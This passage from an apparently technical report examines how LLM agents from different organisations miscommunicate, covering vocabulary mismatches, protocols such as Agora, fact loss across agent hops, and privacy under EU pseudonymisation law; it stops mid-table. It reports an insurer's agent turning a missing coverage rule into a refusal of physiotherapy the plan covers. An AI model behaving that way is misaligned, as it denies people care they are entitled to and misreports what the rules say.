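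The clinic's message omits that the pain has lasted 12 weeks, although its agent's instructions require the duration. The specialist's guidance defines moderate knee pain as pain that has lasted at least six to eight weeks, so the specialist's agent could not check whether the clinic's "moderate" met that definition. Its reply still refers to "early functional limitation", which nothing in the clinic's message supports. The omission did no harm here because 12 weeks is long enough to meet the definition. But the clinic's table does not define "moderate", and the message would have read the same for a patient with three weeks of pain.

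The phrase "conservative management" caused more trouble. In the specialist's guidance, it is the heading for a four-step sequence that starts with advice on activity and weight, moves on to painkillers and physiotherapy, and ends with considering an injection. The clinic's records have a column for "conservative" treatment that lists drugs, exercises and physiotherapy. The insurer's rules do not contain the phrase.

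The insurer's agent probably looked for a rule on conservative management, found none and reported the missing rule as a refusal. This is uncertain because Vaughan and Vaughan call the trace "simplified" and present the specialist's reply as typical and the verdict as an example, so the lines may not all come from one run. The printed message also has a placeholder instead of the token, so the patient's plan is unknown. If it was Plan C, which excludes the injection, the agent may have applied that exclusion to the wrong treatment. The verdict is defensible for painkillers, which no rule mentions, but wrong for physiotherapy, which the specialist had just recommended. The insurer's agent then suggested that the user consider "reviewing plan options", so a patient might have changed insurance to get something that every plan already covers.

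The insurer's agent needed a third possible answer, "no matching rule". Shan, Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Ontology-Governed Epistemic Authorization in Heterogeneous LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, show how software can handle such gaps. Agents fill in a short record that allows "unknown" and "conflicting" as values. A program then applies the decision policy to every combination of possible values for the unresolved fields, and acts only if every combination leads to the same action.

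In the printed exchange, this method would treat the proposed treatment as unknown and check both treatments against the insurer's rules. Plan C covers physiotherapy but not the injection, so the program would stop and request clarification. It would also stop under Plan A, which covers the injection only after six weeks of physiotherapy. Plan B requires only that simple painkillers have failed. If the insurer accepted that they had, both treatments would be covered, and the program could answer "covered" without knowing which one the clinic meant. The guarantee holds only if the list of possible values is complete. If the clinic had meant advice on losing weight, which the program had not checked, "covered" could be wrong.

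Shan and colleagues tested the method on decisions about software vulnerabilities. The system chose exactly the right action every time when a program applied the policy, but only 24.2 per cent of the time when a language model applied it. In a separate test with 36 cases, three models read the same evidence and sometimes disagreed. Recording every disagreement as "conflicting" produced no wrong authorisations in the 12 cases where the right response was to wait, and a decision in 17 of the other 24. A majority vote produced one wrong authorisation and 20 decisions. These numbers are small, but they show a clear trade-off between keeping disagreements visible and reaching more decisions.

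A simpler safeguard would also have caught the error. The insurer could require every verdict to include the rule behind it, and software could reject any "not covered" verdict without one. The agent would have had no rule to cite for conservative management.

### One word with two working meanings

Semantic divergence occurs when two organisations use the same word to mean different things. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan et al., 2026), a framework prepared for the Australian government, gives "deadline" and "authorised" as examples. A supplier may take a deadline to be the day the goods leave its warehouse, while the customer takes it to be the day they arrive. A hospital may call a treatment authorised once a consultant has approved it, while an insurer may do so only once it has agreed to pay. Each agent acts correctly on its own reading, so neither reports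 an error.

A schema does not solve this. Software can check that the "deadline" field contains a valid date and that "authorised" contains "true" or "false", but it cannot determine which event the date refers to or who gave the permission. Reid and colleagues recommend common message schemas but note that agents can still interpret the fields differently. A schema can even hide the problem, because reducing "the parts must reach us by Friday" to a date in a field removes the event that the deadline applies to.

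A wrong value that passes the format check can do a lot of damage. In *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026), researchers changed one value in an agent's first tool call to a wrong one that the schema still permitted. In the 376 runs where the altered call executed cleanly, the share of wrong results rose from 26.3 to 71.0 per cent when graded by an automatic checker, and from 80.1 to 89.6 per cent when graded by three language models. The agents rarely recovered by noticing the odd result and repeating the call correctly. The tests included older models such as GPT-4o-mini, so current agents may recover more often, but they too would need some sign that a value was wrong.

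Existing standards leave most of this work to their users. *Beyond Message Passing* (Yuan, Lyu et al., 2026) compares the specifications of 18 agent protocols. Most define how to deliver and format messages, but only a few, including A2A and Agora, explicitly support clarifying what a message means. The paper gives the example of a request to book a flight to Springfield, where a human travel agent would ask which Springfield. An agent using A2A could pause the task to ask, but only if it notices that the name is ambiguous, whereas "deadline" does not look ambiguous to either side.

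Repeated contact may not solve the problem either. People who often discuss the same things settle on short names for them, agreements that psychologists call conceptual pacts. *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific* (2026) reports that pairs of language-model agents succeeded in picture-description games without forming such pacts. In successful rounds, the agents used about 59 tokens per turn, compared with 7 for people. If two companies want their agents to share a vocabulary, someone will probably have to arrange it.

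### Letting the agents reconcile their vocabularies

One proposal is to let the agents work out the differences themselves. *Automated Agent-to-Agent Ontology Reconciliation for Cognitive Network Management Systems* (Janz, Yu and colleagues, 2026) sets out a procedure for telecommunications network operators. It is an individual draft with no formal standing, submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards.

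Each agent first writes down what the terms in its own data model mean. The agents then compare these meanings in conversation, using definitions, examples and counter-examples, and ask a human expert when they get stuck. They use the matches they agree on to generate a translator, an ordinary program that converts one organisation's records into the other's format. Language models do the computationally heavy work only once, because later messages pass through the translator without them.

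Janz and colleagues distinguish three kinds of difference, all of which appear in the clinic prototype:

- **Names.** The clinic writes "physio" where the insurer writes "physiotherapy". A dictionary entry resolves this.
- **Structure.** The clinic lists all earlier treatments in one field, while the insurer attaches prerequisites to each plan and treatment. A program can convert one layout into the other.
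- **Content.** The insurer asks whether simple painkillers have failed, but the clinic records only which drug the patient took and for how long. No translation can supply the missing fact.

When one agent lacks a concept that the other uses, it can reject the concept, apply a fixed policy, ask a person or add the concept to its vocabulary. Janz and colleagues prefer adding the concept, and recording the change, when the available descriptions are good enough. They also require agents to report when they cannot match a concept rather than invent a match. That requirement would have prevented the likely error in the printed exchange.

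This approach is attractive mainly because it could replace much of the integration work that engineers now do by hand, including the updates when either side changes its data. Its weak point is testing. The default test sends records through the translator and back and checks that they return unchanged. If the translator copies the supplier's "deadline", meaning dispatch, into the customer's "deadline", meaning arrival, the date returns unchanged and the test passes, but the goods arrive late. Janz and colleagues recognise this problem when they write "Denotation is not behaviour", and they call for validation in the setting where the receiver will use the data. A useful test would therefore run complete cases and compare the resulting decisions with known answers.

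The draft describes possible uses but includes no test results. In a small experiment in *Consistency Is Not Coherence* (2026), a language model with 30 billion parameters matched terms between defence data standards and got 6 of 12 right. A version trained on one of the standards got 7. Both did well where the names already matched and badly where the standards really differed. Larger models may do better, but the experiment suggests that people should review the proposed matches, especially those that are based on similar names.

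### Agora: free text first, then an agreed routine

*A Scalable Communication Protocol for Networks of Large Language Models* (Marro, La Malfa and colleagues, 2024) introduces Agora, a protocol in which agents use free text for rare exchanges and develop a fixed format for frequent ones. In the paper's example, a tour company's agent asks a weather service's agent for forecasts. The agents begin in ordinary sentences and, after several exchanges, negotiate a format. The request contains a place and a date, and the reply contains a temperature in degrees Celsius, precipitation in millimetres and one of four weather conditions. Each agent then writes a small program to handle its side, so routine requests no longer need the language models. If a program fails, the agents return to free text.

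The agreed format is written in a plain-text protocol document. Each later message carries a hash of that document, so the receiver can check that it has exactly the same text. This enforced check prevents one side from using an old version unnoticed, but it does not ensure that both sides understand the text in the same way. If the document specifies only "temperature" for a given date, one program may return the day's maximum while the other expects the average.

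Marro and colleagues mainly measured cost in their tests. In the weather example, the negotiation and the programs cost 4.3 US cents, while each exchange in free text cost 2 cents, so the format was cheaper overall by the third use. They also built a network of 100 agents, with 85 assistants and 15 services such as taxis, hotels and restaurants. Handling 1,000 requests cost $7.67 with Agora and $36.23 with free text alone. The agents shared protocol documents, so some could use formats they had not negotiated.

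*ProtocolBench* (Du, Su and colleagues, 2025) later compared Agora with three other protocols, using the same models and tasks. In a test with a stream of 1,000 requests, Agora averaged 13.14 seconds per request, against 9.66 for ACP, the fastest protocol. In another test, the researchers repeatedly shut down three of eight agents. Agora found answers at 81 per cent of its earlier rate, the lowest of the four, compared with 99 per cent for A2A. Neither these tests nor the original demonstrations measured whether two agents with the same document gave its fields the same meaning.

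*A Layered Protocol Architecture for the Internet of Agents* (2025) proposes a stricter version of the idea. Before exchanging any work, agents would choose a shared vocabulary with a version number and lock it for the session. An undefined or ambiguous term would start a separate exchange to settle its meaning. This would have stopped "conservative management" when it reached the insurer, provided that the software accepted only listed terms.

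Agora has not become the usual choice. *Empirical Comparison of Agent Communication Protocols for Task Orchestration* (2026) names A2A as one of two protocols that became de facto standards in 2025 and 2026. Companies that use A2A can still borrow Agora's idea of defining their fields in a document and citing its hash in each message.

### A short glossary, tested before use

The third remedy is for people at the two organisations to agree on the meaning of the few words that determine the outcome. For the clinic and the insurer, a definition might state that "completed physiotherapy" means at least six weeks of sessions with a registered physiotherapist, that home exercises do not count, and that the insurer decides cases in which the patient missed sessions. Reid and colleagues recommend putting such definitions in the agreement between the organisations, along with a clause on how to settle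 disputes. Otherwise each side can maintain that its agent acted correctly.

It makes sense to start with only the definitions that one task needs. *Toward Agentic AI-Ready Workflows in Built Environment Organizations* (2026), which studies construction companies, describes how the industry's common data standard, IFC, fell short of its promise of shared meaning for decades, largely because everyone benefits from shared definitions but individual firms pay for them. Two companies that need twenty definitions for one task can split the cost and see the benefit directly. However, an insurer that works with many clinics may end up with many slightly different glossaries unless it publishes one and asks every clinic to use it.

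Two models can also read the same definition differently. *Verifiable Semantics for Agent-to-Agent Communication* (Schoenegger, Carlson and colleagues, 2026) proposes a test for this. Both agents see the same set of cases and answer yes, no or undecided to whether a term applies to each one. The organisations count the cases in which one agent answers yes and the other no. They approve the term only if the true rate of contradiction is very likely below a chosen limit and both agents gave a definite answer often enough.

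The number of cases required is manageable. Under the statistical rule that Schoenegger and colleagues use, the upper bound on the contradiction rate after *k* cases without a contradiction is *z*² / (*k* + *z*²), where *z* is 1.645 for 95 per cent confidence. Keeping this bound below 5 per cent requires 52 cases with no contradictions, or 87 with one. Keeping it below 2 per cent requires at least 133 cases. The clinic and the insurer could test "completed physiotherapy" on invented patients in an afternoon. Many of these patients should be borderline cases, since easy ones would make the agreement look better than it is.

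Schoenegger and colleagues tried the method on two versions of a small Qwen model, which they had trained to moderate online content differently. Only two of the six terms, "benign" and "sensitive", passed. Restricting the agents to those two reduced disagreement from 5.3 to 2.6 per cent, but left them unable to use "harmful" or "spam". In 95 of 100 simulated runs with agents that gave words random meanings, no term passed. A glossary test can therefore show that two agents are not ready to work together.

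An approved term can become unreliable if an agent starts using it differently. When the researchers changed one simulated agent's use of a term without updating the approved list, disagreement rose from 2.2 to 4.6 per cent. They repeated the test and found the changed term, and removing it brought the rate back to about 2 per cent. Organisations should therefore repeat the test after any change of model or instructions. The method tests terms one at a time, so agents that agree on "high" and "risk" may still disagree on "high-risk". It also relies on agents answering in the test as they would in real work.

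For most pairs of organisations, a tested glossary is the best place to start, because it takes little effort and covers the words that determine how cases are decided. A fixed format like Agora's is worth using when the same request recurs often. Reconciling terms through dialogue, with people reviewing the result, suits larger vocabularies that change frequently.

### What should never be left to prose

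Some references are too important to depend on a model's reading of a paragraph. They need a fixed field that software can check, even if the rest of the message is free text.

| Reference | What can go wrong in prose | What to send |
|---|---|---|
| Person | The description fits several people, or the wrong one | A token or member number that software inserts |
| Request | "The knee case from Tuesday" fits two requests | A number that both sides quote in every message |
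| Treatment or product | The receiver has no rule for "conservative management" | A code from a published list |
| Rule | The terms have changed since the sender last saw them | The plan, the rule and its version |
| Amount or date | The sides assume different units, currencies or events | A value with its unit, or a date with its time zone and event |
| Outcome | A missing rule becomes a refusal | One of a few fixed answers, including "no matching rule" and "more information needed" |
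| Permission | "Authorised" may mean approved by a doctor or accepted for payment | Who gave permission, for what and until when |

Software cannot check whether the clinic chose the right value for a field, so the glossary is still necessary. If a field such as permission commits someone to pay, the parties should also confirm its meaning before they act.

Prose is still better for describing symptoms, unusual circumstances and the reasons for a request. The insurer's agent can also check the fields against it. If the code is for an injection but the paragraph describes physiotherapy, the agent should return the message and ask the clinic which treatment it meant rather than choose one itself.

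## Passing information through several agents

In the clinic prototype, the facts about the patient's knee go from the clinic's agent to the insurer's and then to the specialist's. Each transfer from one agent to the next is called a hop, and a model rewrites the facts before each hop.

What each agent does to the information usually matters more than the number of hops. Suppose a patient's record lists 12 weeks of knee pain. An agent can copy this ("12 weeks"), summarise it ("long-standing pain"), interpret it ("meets the definition of moderate") or make a decision based on it ("appropriate now"). Ordinary software can copy the text without a model and check the copy against the original. Summaries, interpretations and decisions all leave something out. Experiments on chains of agents reach very different results largely because they set different tasks.

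### Copying a brief six times

*Faithful, Not Corrective* (Zeng, 2026) tested how well facts survive repeated copying by a chain of agents. A program generated short work briefs, each containing twelve facts, such as the owner of a support ticket, a deadline in days and a forbidden action. The first agent wrote out the whole brief again, and each later agent did the same using only the previous message. After each of six hops, a strong model answered twelve questions from the message, and a program compared its answers with the original facts.

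Zeng ran the relay in five formats:

- free prose
- prose with an instruction to convey every fact and keep numbers, names and codes word for word
- JSON, a common data format, with six fixed headings
- lines that each give a subject, a relation and an object
- lines that each give a label and a value, with no fixed list of labels

The strong model was DeepSeek-v4-flash. The weak one was a version of Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters, small enough to run on a single consumer graphics card.

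After six hops, the strong model had kept at least 97.3 per cent of the facts in every format. Prose with the instruction kept all of them, and JSON kept 99.8 per cent. Most of the loss came at the first hop, when the model converted the brief into the format. Only free prose lost more facts after that, a further 0.4 percentage points. Zeng also asked each agent to explain which part of the brief was most urgent before passing the brief on. This made the messages 24 to 53 per cent longer but changed the share of facts kept by less than two percentage points.

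With the weak model, between 61.2 and 81.7 per cent of the facts survived six hops, depending on the format. Zeng also counted how many facts were still present word for word, which requires no model as a judge:

| Format, weak model | After one hop | After six hops |
|---|---|---|
| Prose with the instruction | 94.7% | 81.5% |
| JSON with fixed headings | 84.2% | 80.0% |
| Free prose | 87.3% | 70.7% |
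| Subject, relation, object | 83.0% | 64.5% |
| Label and value | 72.5% | 59.3% |

With a weak model, JSON loses more at the first hop than either kind of prose, because converting prose into a rigid structure is difficult. After that, the fixed headings seem to help, probably because each fact has a set place in the message. JSON lost about 4 points over the next five hops, while free prose lost nearly 17. The lines of labels and values, which had no fixed headings, also kept losing facts. The format has little effect on a strong model, which rarely makes mistakes when converting or copying. Zeng cautions that the models' familiarity with JSON may explain part of its advantage.

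The weak model lost facts, but only about 1 per cent of its messages were invalid JSON. A program that checked only whether the JSON was valid would have accepted almost all of them. A stricter schema, with a required field for every critical value, would catch missing values but not wrong ones.

Zeng recommends choosing a format that suits the weakest model in the chain. This is hard between organisations, because each chooses its own model and may replace it with a cheaper one without telling the others.

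### Why errors survive

To see what happens to an error, Zeng used software to replace the owner's name after the third hop with another plausible name, such as "Hassan Petrov" for "Felix Okafor". The relay then continued separately from the original and the altered message. Zeng ran this test only with the weak model. The wrong name was still there at the sixth hop in 83 to 100 per cent of the altered chains, depending on the format, while the right name survived in 86 to 100 per cent of the unaltered chains.

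JSON preserved the wrong name in 97 per cent of chains. Giving a value a fixed field helps keep it from being dropped, whether or not it is correct. A check against the schema would not have caught the error, because "Hassan Petrov" is a valid name.

The error did not spread detectably to the other eleven facts, although for free prose the results can't rule out a loss of up to 13 points. An error in a fact that others depend on, such as the start date of a schedule, might do more damage.

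Nothing else in the brief indicated who the owner was, so no reader could have corrected the name. Error-correcting codes, which repair damaged data on disks and phone networks, add information that must agree with the rest. People can do something similar in a message by giving the weekday with a date, or the total of an order with its items. A careful reader would then notice a mismatch, but might still have to ask which value was right. Zeng did not test this kind of redundancy.

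### From single facts to whole messages

Losing even 2.7 per cent of the facts can matter, because a decision may depend on several of them. If each fact survives with probability *p*, independently of the others, twelve facts will all survive with probability *p*¹².

| Share of facts kept after six hops | All twelve arrive | Three particular facts arrive |
|---|---|---|
| 97.3% (strong model, worst format) | 72% | 92% |
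| 81.7% (weak model, best format) | 9% | 55% |
| 61.2% (weak model, worst format) | 0.3% | 23% |

The third column is the more useful one when the decision depends on only three of the facts.

Losses are assumed to be independent, but in practice they may cluster. For example, a model that stops writing too early drops several facts at once. For the same average, clustering leaves more messages complete. If 97.3 per cent of facts survive on average, the share of complete messages could be between 67.6 per cent (if no message loses more than one fact) and 97.3 per cent (if every damaged message loses all twelve). At an average of 81.7 per cent, it could be between zero and 81.7 per cent. A test should therefore count complete messages directly.

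Estimating a chain's losses by compounding the rate from one hop can be just as misleading. With the weak model, free prose kept 87.3 per cent of the facts word for word at the first hop. If every hop had kept that share, only 44 per cent would have remained after six, but 70.7 per cent did. The first hop includes rewriting the brief, and the facts that survive it may also be easier to keep. An organisation has to test the whole chain to find out how much information is lost.

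A simple formula does exist for chains in which every hop is equally unreliable and no agent adds evidence. Liu, Kong and Pei (2026), in *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy*, apply it to a yes-or-no answer. Let μ be twice the accuracy minus one, so that μ is 1 for an agent that is always right and 0 for one that guesses. If each hop reverses the answer with probability ε, and γ = 1 − 2ε, then after *L* hops

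μ_L = γ^L μ₀

Suppose the first agent is right 95 per cent of the time and each hop reverses the answer 5 per cent of the time. Then μ₀ = γ = 0.9, and accuracy falls to 76.6 per cent after five hops and approaches 50 per cent as the chain grows. If the agents pass on a numerical estimate instead, and each hop adds an independent error with variance σ², the mean squared error rises from *v*₀ to *v*₀ + *L*σ² after *L* hops.

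A constant γ does not fit Zeng's strong model, which lost the most information at the first hop and then copied almost perfectly. The formula also doesn't describe the whole clinic prototype, because the insurer adds its coverage rules and the specialist adds medical guidance. It is more relevant to the facts passed from the clinic to the specialist, since neither the insurer nor the specialist has its own record of the patient's knee.

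Correlated errors also weaken the safeguard of sending the same answer by several routes. Suppose three agents each pass the answer on wrongly 10 per cent of the time, and the receiver accepts the majority version. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong 2.8 per cent of the time. If the agents act as a single agent half the time and otherwise err independently, which is how Liu, Kong and Pei model a correlation of 0.5, the majority is wrong 6.4 per cent of the time. Agents built on the same model may well share mistakes, so three routes can offer much less protection than they seem to.

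Correlation between errors at successive steps in one chain may matter less. For chains of 60 tool calls by a Mistral model, *Information Fidelity in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) reports accumulated distortion of 30.8 when errors depended moderately on earlier ones and 33.3 when they depended on them strongly.

### When agents interpret on the way

In *On the Reliability Limits of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Planning*, Ao, Gao and Simchi-Levi (2026) found a far larger loss. They used 200 four-option multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of general and academic knowledge. GPT-4.1-mini answered 90.7 per cent correctly on its own. Chains of agents using the same model answered 41.2 per cent correctly with two agents, 43.5 per cent with three and 22.5 per cent with five. Guessing would have given 25 per cent. The accuracy of o4-mini, a stronger reasoning model, fell from 89.9 per cent alone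 to 37.0 per cent with three agents.

The agents' instructions explain much of the difference from Zeng's results. Zeng's agents had to pass on the complete brief. In the three-agent chain, the first agent read the question and its options, then wrote two or three paragraphs about what the question was asking and which fields of knowledge it involved. It was told not to answer. The second agent reasoned about the options using only those paragraphs, and the third chose a letter using only the second agent's text. If the first agent didn't list the options, the later agents couldn't know which letter stood for which answer.

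The loss in these results was also uneven across hops. Of the 68 points lost between one agent and five, about 50 were lost with the second agent, and a third made little difference.

A mathematical result in the same paper is consistent with both experiments. If *Y* is the right answer, *M*₀ the original information and *M*₁ to *M_L* the successive messages, the information about *Y* that a chain loses is

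*I*(*Y*; *M*₀ | *M*₁) + *I*(*Y*; *M*₁ | *M*₂) + … + *I*(*Y*; *M*_{L−1} | *M_L*)

Each term is the amount of information about the answer lost at one hop. The term is zero when an agent copies the message perfectly, so a chain of perfect copies loses nothing, however long it is. A single vague analysis can lose nearly all of the information. No term is negative, so agents that see only the messages cannot recover information lost at an earlier hop by discussing them further.

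Ao and colleagues also tried a three-agent chain that passed on a probability for each option instead of prose. On 50 of the questions, it scored 75.2 per cent, compared with 58.1 per cent for prose. The comparison is biased towards probabilities because the first agent in that chain gave its view of the answer, which the first agent in the prose chain was told not to do. Prose that stated the answer and the reasons for it might have scored much higher.

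Another agent or tool can still help if it supplies new information. When Ao and colleagues asked a model about invented entities, access to a database about those entities raised its accuracy from 24.3 to 82.7 per cent. Access to Wikipedia did not raise the model's accuracy on the MMLU questions, which was already 90.7 per cent, probably because the model already had most of the information it needed.

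Agents that rewrite text for a new purpose can also change its meaning. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a chain of three agents that interpreted a technical report, turned it into an advertisement and polished the result. The meaning drifted for every report tested, as judged by GPT-5. Advertisements always leave out much of a technical report, so the experiment is weak evidence about agents asked to relay information faithfully. It does show that meaning can drift when later agents can't see the original report and have no instruction to preserve its meaning.

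### Summaries of summaries

In Zeng's experiment, the first agent was given every fact. Agents that investigate something have to find the facts themselves, and they may need to hand over their work before they have finished. Liu (2026) studied this in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, using 56 small text-based games whose rules the agents had to discover. In one game, the player sees two dials, two buttons and four lamps, and has to work out that two of the lamps show how to set the dials.

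Each game allowed eight attempts, which Liu calls lives, each from a different starting position. In one arrangement, a single agent played all eight lives and remembered everything. In another, eight agents played one life each, and each left the next a note of at most 300 characters. The game's designers could state all the rules within that limit, and every model scored well when it had their note.

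All six models that Liu tested did worse with notes than with a full memory. Depending on the model, between 19 and 48 per cent of what an agent gained from its own history did not get through the chain. Two further arrangements show where the loss came from. These are the results for GPT-6.1 Sol in the ten games where it lost most:

| What an agent had from earlier lives | Average score out of 5 |
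|---|---|
| A note written from the previous note and one life | 1.65 |
| A note of the same length, written from the full record | 3.47 |
| The full record of screens and actions | 4.29 |
| Its own memory of playing every life | 4.24 |

A new agent with the full record did as well as the agent that had played all the lives, so changing agents did not lower the score. Compressing the record once lowered it by 0.82 points, and writing each note from the previous note lowered it by another 1.82. Writing each note from the record instead removed 70 per cent of the loss. It removed 82 per cent for GPT-6 Astra and 40 per cent for the weaker GPT-5.6 Terra. The benefit was smaller in ordinary cases. Across all 56 games, writing from the record raised GPT-6.1 Sol's score from 3.77 to 4.16, compared with 4.41 for a full memory.

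An agent can discover some rules only by comparing several lives. A lamp's colour may mean nothing in the first life, so the agent leaves it out of the note, and the next agent has nothing to compare its own observation with. The notes preserved conclusions well but did little to help agents reach them. With GPT-6.1 Sol, a rule that was right in one note was right in the next 89 per cent of the time, while a rule missing from one note appeared in the next only 14 per cent of the time. Wrong rules were rare, but the next agent corrected only 16 per cent of them and repeated 60 per cent.

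Liu asked the writers to revise the inherited note, to mark which rules they had verified, or to list what was confirmed, ruled out and still open, but these instructions did not help much. Longer notes helped. At 1,500 characters, GPT-6.1 Sol's ordinary notes led to a score of 3.83 in the ten hardest cases, probably because they had room for raw observations as well as conclusions.

The loss almost disappeared in games that the model could solve within two lives. Agents should therefore lose much less information when they hand off a settled fact, such as the terms of an insurance plan, than when they hand off an unfinished investigation. When a manufacturer, a carrier and a warehouse investigate why some shipments arrive damaged, the crucial detail may be one that each considers unimportant.

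Liu's remedy is harder to apply between organisations because data locality keeps the full record with its owner. The owner can still write each new summary from that record instead of updating the last summary. For example, a clinic that sends a second inquiry a month later should write it from the patient's file. When the evidence is spread across several organisations, no single writer can see all of it. The next best option is for each organisation to send dates, readings and other observations along with its conclusions, as far as its disclosure rules allow.

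### Designing the chain

The simplest way to protect information is to remove hops that add nothing to it. In the clinic prototype, the clinic could send its medical account directly to the specialist, and the insurer could receive the specialist's opinion, though this would require a new connection between the clinic and the specialist. If the insurer has to stay in the middle, its software can forward the clinic's medical paragraph unchanged and leave out the patient's token, as long as the clinic puts the token in a separate field. The insurer's agent can then add its own comments underneath. Using software to forward the paragraph enforces an exact copy, so any restriction on its use isn't lost in a rewrite.

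Later agents also need a way to return to the source. Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Re-derivability Decides What a Staged Agent Pipeline Recovers After an Upstream Fault*, tested this on 120 arithmetic word problems. Four agents in turn extracted the numbers, set up the calculation, carried it out and formatted the answer, each seeing only the previous agent's output. With Qwen3-14B, one of the four models tested, the chain solved 56.7 per cent of the problems, while a single call to the same model solved 83.3 per cent. When the researchers planted a wrong intermediate result and a wrong answer at the first stage, the chain's accuracy fell to 20.8 per cent. Showing the original problem to the second agent raised it to 53.3 per cent, and showing it to all three later agents raised it to 60.0 per cent. Showing a version of the problem with every word blanked out did not improve accuracy,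 so the benefit came from the problem's content and not from a longer prompt.

Access to the source also determined whether a reviewer was useful. With both Qwen models in the test, adding a reviewer that could not see the original problem changed none of the results. Passing on the full message history did not replace access to the original problem, because the history contained the planted error. When agents belong to different organisations, a reviewing agent therefore needs permission to question the organisation that holds the record.

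Values that could change the decision should keep their exact wording. Zeng's instruction to preserve numbers, names and codes was enough for the strong model, whose messages were 26 per cent shorter than the JSON ones, but the weak model still lost nearly a fifth of the facts after six hops. If the critical values are already in fixed fields, software can copy them from one message to the next, and the agents need to write only the prose around them.

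Finally, the organisation that holds the record can use Zeng's method of measuring loss to test whether the important facts arrived. The clinic prepares a few questions with definite answers, such as "How long has the patient had knee pain?" The specialist's agent answers them from the message it received, or replies "not stated" if the answer isn't there. The answers should go straight back to the clinic, since another agent could alter them on the way. The clinic's software should compare them with the patient's record, because comparing them with the latest message would miss any error that an earlier agent had introduced. In the exchange that Vaughan and Vaughan printed, the right answer from the specialist's agent would have been "not stated", and the clinic would have learned that its own message had left out the 12 weeks.

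## Keeping data private and use restrictions attached

Including exact facts in a message helps with the decision but reduces the patient's privacy, because every agent and employee who later reads the message also learns those facts.

### What data locality protects

Data locality is the rule that each organisation's records stay on its own systems. In the clinic prototype, software enforces this for stored files, so the insurer's agent cannot open them. But the clinic's own agent can, and any fact it writes in a message leaves the clinic.

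Vaughan and Vaughan claim more than this. They write that no dataset is ever "partially revealed" to another organisation, and they express the rule as

*D* ∩ *m* = ∅

Under this rule, the sender's data *D* and the message *m* must have nothing in common, but the printed exchange breaks it. The message about patient CLN-0001 copies most of the clinical record, including the word "moderate" and the two weeks of anti-inflammatory painkillers. It also mentions home exercises, which no other patient in the table has done, so anyone with the clinic's table could identify the patient from that detail alone.

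If *D* means a set of complete rows, the formula holds even when the clinic's agent retells the whole file in prose, because a paragraph is never a row. A better measure is the conditional mutual information *I*(*D*; *m* | *q*), which is how much the message reveals about the data to someone who already knows the request *q*. If it were zero, the message would be just as likely whatever the patient's record contained, and the insurer's decision could not depend on that record. Every useful message therefore discloses something, and the aim is to disclose no more than the decision requires. Under Plan A, for example, the coverage rule for a knee injection depends on two yes-or-no facts: whether the patient has had six weeks of physiotherapy, and whether simple painkillers have failed.

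Records can also leave the clinic less visibly, through the language model. Orpius withholds the clinic's secret key from the company that supplies the model, but the model has to read the patient's record to summarise it. If the supplier runs the model on its own servers, the record is sent there. A clinic that wants to keep records strictly local has to run the model itself.

### Who can still identify the patient

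The clinic's message refers to the patient only by the pseudonymous token, and Vaughan and Vaughan write that no agent "receives or reconstructs patient identity". But the insurer's enrolment table pairs each token with an insurance number, and a real insurer knows which member has that number. The insurer therefore learns from the message that a particular member has moderate knee pain. Because a patient's token never changes, the insurer can also link every later inquiry about the same person. The token does hide the patient's identity from someone who intercepts the message and has neither the enrolment table nor the key.

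EU law calls this technique pseudonymisation. It means processing personal data so that nobody can link them to a particular person without additional information, which the organisation must keep separately and protect. In September 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled on whether such data are still personal data for a company that receives only the coded version.

The case, *European Data Protection Supervisor v Single Resolution Board* (CJEU, 2025), followed the failure of a Spanish bank in 2017. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency for failing banks, invited the bank's former shareholders and creditors to comment on whether they should receive compensation. Each comment had a random 33-digit code that only the SRB could link to a name. The SRB sent 1,104 comments to the consultancy Deloitte, and some commenters complained that nobody had told them Deloitte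 would receive their data. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees EU bodies, agreed with them, but a lower court annulled its decision.

The press summary of the ruling, the CJEU's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025), contains three findings:

- A personal opinion relates to the person who expressed it, so the EDPS did not have to examine the comments' content, purpose or effects to establish this.
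- Pseudonymised data are not personal data for everyone in every case. If a recipient cannot identify the people concerned, the data may not be personal in its hands.
- The duty to tell people who will receive their data depends on what the organisation collecting the data knows at that time. The SRB could identify the authors, so the duty applied whether or not Deloitte could.

The court set aside the lower court's judgment and sent the case back. According to the Data Protection Report's *Pseudonymised data could fall outside data protection law* (2025), pseudonymised data fall outside the definition of personal data only if the recipient cannot reverse the pseudonymisation. The test considers every means that someone is reasonably likely to use, given the cost, time and available technology. The case concerned a regulation for EU institutions, but the law firm Baker Botts' *CJEU Clarifies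 Requirements and Definition of Pseudonymisation* notes that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which covers companies, defines personal data and pseudonymisation identically.

On this reading, the three organisations in the prototype would have different legal positions. The clinic knows who its patients are, so it handles personal data and has to tell patients that the insurer will receive their data. The insurer can match the token to a member, so it handles personal data too. The specialist should receive neither a name nor a token, and the account it reads may not be personal data if it has no reasonable way to find out who the patient is. Free text weakens that argument, because a paragraph that mentions a rare condition, an occupation and a small town may fit only one person.

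The EU is revising these rules. In October 2026, White reported in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the member states want to keep the GDPR's definition of personal data and add standards for pseudonymisation. They still have to negotiate the final text.

### Summaries lose restrictions before they lose facts

A clinic may attach a use restriction to what it sends, such as "for the coverage decision only". A use restriction limits who may see a fact or what they may do with it. In free text the restriction is just another sentence, so an agent that summarises the message can keep the fact and drop the restriction.

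Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *Facts Without Rules*, measured how often this happens. They wrote 36 short scenarios in areas such as scheduling, human resources and medical administration. Each includes facts the next agent needs, sensitive details it doesn't need, and statements about how others should treat the information. Some of these statements limit the audience ("for the coordinator only") or forbid disclosure ("do not include in the final report"). Others attribute a fact to a private source ("Alex told me this privately") or mark it as uncertain ("not confirmed"). The researchers call all these statements boundary markers, and most are use restrictions.

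A model summarised each scenario for the next agent. A second model then scored every marker and every necessary fact in the summary: 1 if the summary preserved it, 0.75 if it paraphrased it, 0.35 if it weakened it and 0 if it left it out. These are the average scores:

| Model | Markers, ordinary summary | Markers, 40-word limit | Markers, 25-word limit | Facts, 25-word limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
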